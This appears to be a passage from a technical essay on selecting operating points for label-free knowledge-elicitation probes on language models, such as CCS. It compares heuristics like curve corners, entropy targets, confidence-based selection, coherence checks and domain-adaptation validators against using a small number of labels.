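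The rule is also most lenient toward the least reliable models. Suppose a probe tracks "Banana" and "Shed", and the second wording carries a new random word. Half of the credences would switch between 0 and 1, so the average gap would be 0.5, and the rule would set the cap at 0.5 instead of rejecting the probe. Andrews argues instead that violations caused by rewording a problem count as incoherence and deserve a penalty. A developer can reconcile the two positions by penalizing gaps between wordings during training and using only the gap that remains on new wordings as the noise floor.

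The size of the gap doesn't show which wording to trust. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* compared three reasonable prompts on TruthfulQA. Adding an instruction to read each question literally made the unsupervised methods more accurate on Chinchilla-70B, but the researchers had no principled reason to prefer that prompt in advance.

### Taking the corner of the curve

Another rule, which needs no noise estimate, is to plot the curve and pick the point where it bends most sharply. This assumes that beyond that point, a small reduction in one loss brings a large increase in the other. In inverse problems this is the L-curve method, which plots misfit against the size of the solution on logarithmic axes. Knee-detection methods are related and often pick the point farthest from the straight line between the ends of the curve.

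The CCS losses show how much the choice can depend on the formulas. On a question without signal, the coherence loss is v² and the confidence loss is c(1 − v)², where c is 1/4. The sharpest bend on ordinary axes is at

v = c²/(1 + c²)

| Rule | v | Shared credence |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpest bend, CCS losses unchanged | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Sharpest bend, confidence loss multiplied by 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
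| Farthest from the line between the ends, either scale | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the model knows nothing, the honest credence is 0.5 in both "open" and "not open". The sharpest bend in the trade-off curve is near that point, but multiplying the confidence loss by four moves it to 0.25 without changing the probes. The knee-detection rule doesn't depend on the scale, but it always gives 0.25 in this case. Logarithmic axes also remove the effect of scale, but the sharpest bend is again at 0.25, and it points away from the ideal corner.

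If the developer measures confidence with entropy, the frontier may have no corner, because it is either straight or concave. Corners are meaningful on some other curves, such as the information bottleneck curve.

Anatoly Bakushinskii proved in 1984 that rules of this kind, which ignore the noise level, can fail when tiny measurement errors in an inverse problem can cause large errors in the solution. For such problems, no rule that ignores the noise level can guarantee, in the worst case, that the solution approaches the true one as the noise shrinks to zero.

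Suppose such a rule exists, and take a slightly wrong measurement. The same numbers could be an exact measurement of some other cause. The rule gets the same input in both cases, so it has to return that other cause. Since the rule is reliable, the other cause must be close to the true one whenever the error is small. But then small measurement errors never cause large errors in the recovered cause, which contradicts the starting assumption.

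Choosing a point on the coherence curve is a different mathematical problem, but the developer faces a similar ambiguity. Suppose a model gives 0.55 to both "open" and "not open". Its steady credences might be 0.5 and 0.5, with this wording adding 0.05 to each, or it might give 0.55 to both in every wording. A rule that uses only these two numbers can't distinguish these cases. The theorem concerns worst-case errors, so corner rules can still work on ordinary data, but they aren't guaranteed to.

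### Setting entropy from a base rate

A developer who knows roughly how often the right answer is "yes" can set the cutoff to match. Burns and colleagues did this for one of their baselines. The language models' direct answers often favored one option, so the researchers moved the cutoff until half of the answers fell on each side, which raised accuracy by about 5% on average. This suited their datasets, which they had balanced so that each answer was correct half of the time. If 70% of the correct answers were "yes", an even split would leave at least 20% of the answers wrong.

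A base rate sets only an upper limit on mean entropy. Suppose 70% of libraries open on Sundays. A model with no other information should give every library a credence of 0.7, for an entropy of 0.88 bits. A model with access to every library's hours gives credences of 1 and 0, for an entropy of 0. The average credence is 0.7 in both cases, so any mean entropy from 0 to 0.88 bits fits the base rate. If the base rate is 50%, the limit is 1 bit, which is the maximum for a yes-or-no question, so it rules out nothing.

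Choosing a level within the range amounts to a claim about accuracy. The table is based on the assumption that credences match frequencies, so that statements with a credence of 0.8 are true 80% of the time.

| Mean entropy (bits) | Accuracy if every answer is equally confident | Accuracy if the model is certain of some answers and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 70% | 56% |
| 0.72 | 80% | 64% |
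| 0.47 | 90% | 77% |
| 0.29 | 95% | 86% |

CCS averaged 71% accuracy in the tests by Burns and colleagues. Calibrated credences at that accuracy have a mean entropy between 0.58 and 0.87 bits, so a target of 0.47 bits would make the probe overconfident. But Burns and colleagues needed labels to measure that accuracy.

Default targets have the same weakness. Soft Actor-Critic can use a standard entropy target because the reward still measures how well the policy performs. A label-free probe has no such signal to show that its target is wrong.

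### Keeping the run with the lowest loss or the highest confidence

CCS probes trained from different starting points can end up with different answers, so a developer has to pick one. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. They also used the loss to choose between the encoder and decoder in models that have both, taking whichever generally gave a lower loss. For UnifiedQA, that was the encoder.

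Glia, the method in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, trains a group of probes on the same questions in different orders and keeps the most confident probe, the one with the largest sum of |p − 0.5|. Selecting by this sum worked slightly better than selecting by the confidence term of the loss.

Both rules assume that a better score on the training objective goes with better answers. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* gives a counterexample from the yes/no questions of BoolQ. The CCS probe on UnifiedQA's encoder was much more confident than the one on its decoder, but it scored 0.523 on 400 test questions, about chance, while the decoder probe scored 0.978.

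The gap extended beyond BoolQ. In these experiments, choosing the encoder, as Burns and colleagues did for UnifiedQA, would have lowered performance by about 14 points on average across five datasets.

The researchers concluded that CCS outputs are not probabilities. They also found that a probe can be accurate when nearly all its outputs are close to 0.5. This is because the predicted answer depends only on whether the reading for "Yes" is higher than the reading for "No", while confidence also depends on the size of the probe's weights. Comparing two probes' confidence therefore partly compares the size of their weights.

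Either rule could also select a collapsed run with extreme, consistent credences, like some of Dragonevskiy's. The probes that learned Alice's opinions pose a similar problem, because her answers about companies can be as coherent and confident as the correct ones.

### Coherence checks that training did not use

A developer can train on one rule of probability and choose the operating point by how well the credences satisfy another. For example, the loss could use contrast pairs, and the check could use conjunctions, such as "The library is open on Sundays and has a café". If the credences in the two parts are 0.9 and 0.4, the credence in the conjunction has to lie between 0.3 and 0.4.

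Some evidence links coherence to accuracy. Andrews summarizes a 2025 study in which Paleka and colleagues tested forecasts for consistency across negations, conjunctions and conditional probabilities. They measured each violation by how much an adversary could be sure of improving the forecasts. Even models that used extended reasoning had substantial violations, and more consistent models made more accurate forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar's later comparison of 15 models also supports this link.

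Both studies compare different models, however, while a developer choosing an operating point compares versions of one model that has already trained on coherence. Better accuracy may cause better coherence. Andrews cites a study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced violations, although the training didn't target consistency. Training for coherence improves accuracy less reliably. The consistency loss of Yuan and colleagues brought no detectable gain in accuracy, and two of Dragonevskiy's four runs with an incoherence penalty and no anchor collapsed.

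Different checks catch different failures, so a developer needs several. Checking negations catches a probe that affirms everything, but a probe that tracks the words "Banana" and "Shed" passes on contrast pairs. If each question has its own random word, that probe breaks the conjunction rule about half the time.

Andrews suggests having a second model write new problems based on the first model's failures. He also recommends assigning the model one role per batch, such as a weather forecaster, because credences don't have to agree across roles. Checks reused for many rounds of selection become a training signal, so one set has to stay unused until the end.

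Conjunctions can also help determine whether a high output means "yes" or "no", which the CCS loss leaves open. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy in their tests, which requires labels, but they point out that conjunctions could settle the question without them. If the developer joins a statement the probe rates high with one it rates low, one of the two should be false, so the conjunction should be false as well. The probe's rating of the conjunction, high or low, then indicates which outputs mean "no".

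Consistency checks, however many are used, cannot rule out a coherent set of false beliefs. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* argues that capable language models probably represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps them predict text. These beliefs obey the same consistency rules as the model's own knowledge, so a method with extra rules could still find the wrong beliefs.

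### Validators from domain adaptation

Researchers in domain adaptation have studied label-free selection on a much larger scale. They train a classifier on labeled data, such as photographs from an online shop, and adapt it to unlabeled data from another source, such as webcam pictures. To choose the loss weights and other settings of an adaptation method, they use a validator, which is a score computed without labels for the new data.

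Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested validators on a million saved models. They ran ten adaptation methods with 100 random settings each on 31 tasks, saved the model 20 times per run, and compared each validator's ranking of the models with the ranking by true accuracy. Their correlation measure gives extra weight to the models with the highest validator scores or accuracies, because a validator that ranks a useless model first is no help even if it ranks all the others correctly.

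In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) compared 15 validators on 21 tasks, using separate data for adapting, selecting and testing. The table shows results from both studies. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with true accuracy, and 0 means none. The two correlations use different formulas and tasks, so only the order within each column is comparable.

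| Validator | What it rewards | Correlation, Musgrave and colleagues | Correlation, Ericsson and colleagues | Accuracy of selected models, Ericsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Correct answers on the original labeled data | 0.87 | 0.50 | 65.6% |
| AMI | Predictions that match natural clusters in the data | 0.76 | 0.62 | 66.3% |
| BNM | Confident and varied predictions | 0.57 | 0.35 | 64.3% |
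| Entropy | Confident predictions | 0.44 | 0.30 | 62.1% |
| SND | Images that lie close to many others | −0.75 to −0.89 | −0.15 | 34.5% |
| True labels | Correct answers on the new data | | | 69.9% |

Confidence alone is a weak guide for choosing an operating point. Models selected by entropy were, on average, slightly less accurate than a model trained without adaptation, which scored 63.5% when its settings were chosen by source accuracy.

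The better validators also depend on data that a label-free probe lacks. Source accuracy needs a related labeled dataset. In tests by Musgrave and colleagues, AMI had a correlation of 0.76 when it used the original and new data together, but −0.21 on the new data alone. The best validators in the table that need only unlabeled data were BNM, at 0.57, and entropy, at 0.44.

For most adaptation methods, choosing a model with the best validator instead of labels lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. On one group of tasks, the validator ranked the unadapted model highest for six of the ten methods, so their accuracy was the same as the original model's. An earlier study, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), found that no validator it tested was well correlated with accuracy. Discarding models with low accuracy on the original data helped, but the validators still performed far worse than true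 labels.

Adaptation without the original data is the closest parallel to a label-free probe. Ericsson and colleagues warn that such adaptation sometimes fails, and that it is probably impractical because existing validators don't reliably catch the failures.

None of these studies tested probes on language models, but a small calculation shows how BNM would score such probes. BNM puts the predictions in a table with one row per question and adds up the table's singular values, which depend on how large the rows are and how much they vary. For 100 yes/no questions, the score is 7.1 if the probe gives 0.5 to every question, 10 if it is certain of "yes" on every question, and 14.1, the maximum, if it is certain of "yes" on half of the questions and "no" on the other half. Maximizing the score therefore discourages both hedging and giving the same answer every time. But a probe that tracks "Banana"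 and "Shed" perfectly also scores 14.1, because the researchers gave each word to half of the questions.

*Tune it the Right Way* (2021), which introduced SND, acknowledges that some adaptation methods may be hard to tune with any unsupervised score, including SND. It suggests that using a small set of labels may be reasonable in those cases.

### How many labels would settle the choice

Choosing between two operating points takes fewer labels than measuring the accuracy of either one, because only the questions on which the two probes disagree matter. When they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. The developer can run both probes on unlabeled questions and label only those on which they disagree.

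The table shows roughly how many labels a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting the better of two probes with a sign test at the 5% level. The top row uses the BoolQ results for UnifiedQA and assumes that the two probes' errors are unrelated. The other rows are made-up examples.

| Accuracy of the two probes | Share of questions on which they disagree | Share of disagreements the better probe wins | Labels needed, disagreements only | Labels needed, random questions |
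|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 52% | 48% | 98% | 6 | 13 |
| 80% and 70% | 20% | 75% | 30 | 150 |
| 75% and 71% | 10% | 70% | 50 | 500 |
| 75% and 73% | 10% | 60% | 200 | 2,000 |

Six labels would have been enough to avoid the encoder probe with the better confidence score. In tests by Ericsson and colleagues, the best validator did about 4 points worse than selection with true labels. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 50 labels if the probes disagree on a tenth of the questions.

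A developer who only has to choose between the two probes needs fewer labels. If the better probe is right in 70% of their disagreements, the majority of 11 labeled disagreements identifies it 92% of the time. Labeling 11 random questions would also give the developer about a 93% chance of correctly determining whether a high output means "yes" for a probe with 71% accuracy.

Labels also expose errors that no coherence check can find. If one probe answers correctly and another gives Alice's answers, they disagree only on texts about companies, so labeling their disagreements tests the second probe on the one topic it gets wrong. This works only if at least one candidate has learned the truth, since two probes that share a mistake never disagree about it.

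Labeling errors increase the number of labels needed. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, the requirement in the third row rises from 50 to about 75. Systematic errors are worse, because if one probe's outputs match a misconception the labelers share, more labels make the wrong choice look more certain.

Researchers often use labels while developing methods that are label-free in principle. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) state that they checked results against correct answers many times while improving their methods, including the confidence loss. To limit the effect of these checks, they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks until the end. The search that set the weight of the Midpoint-Displacement loss also used labels.

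Choosing an operating point is hardest for questions that no person can answer reliably. Labels then have to come from easier questions, and the best operating point for those may not be the best for hard questions, because the model probably has signal on more of the easy ones. Forecasts are an exception, since their outcomes eventually provide labels. A developer can save the credences from several operating points and compare them once the outcomes are known.
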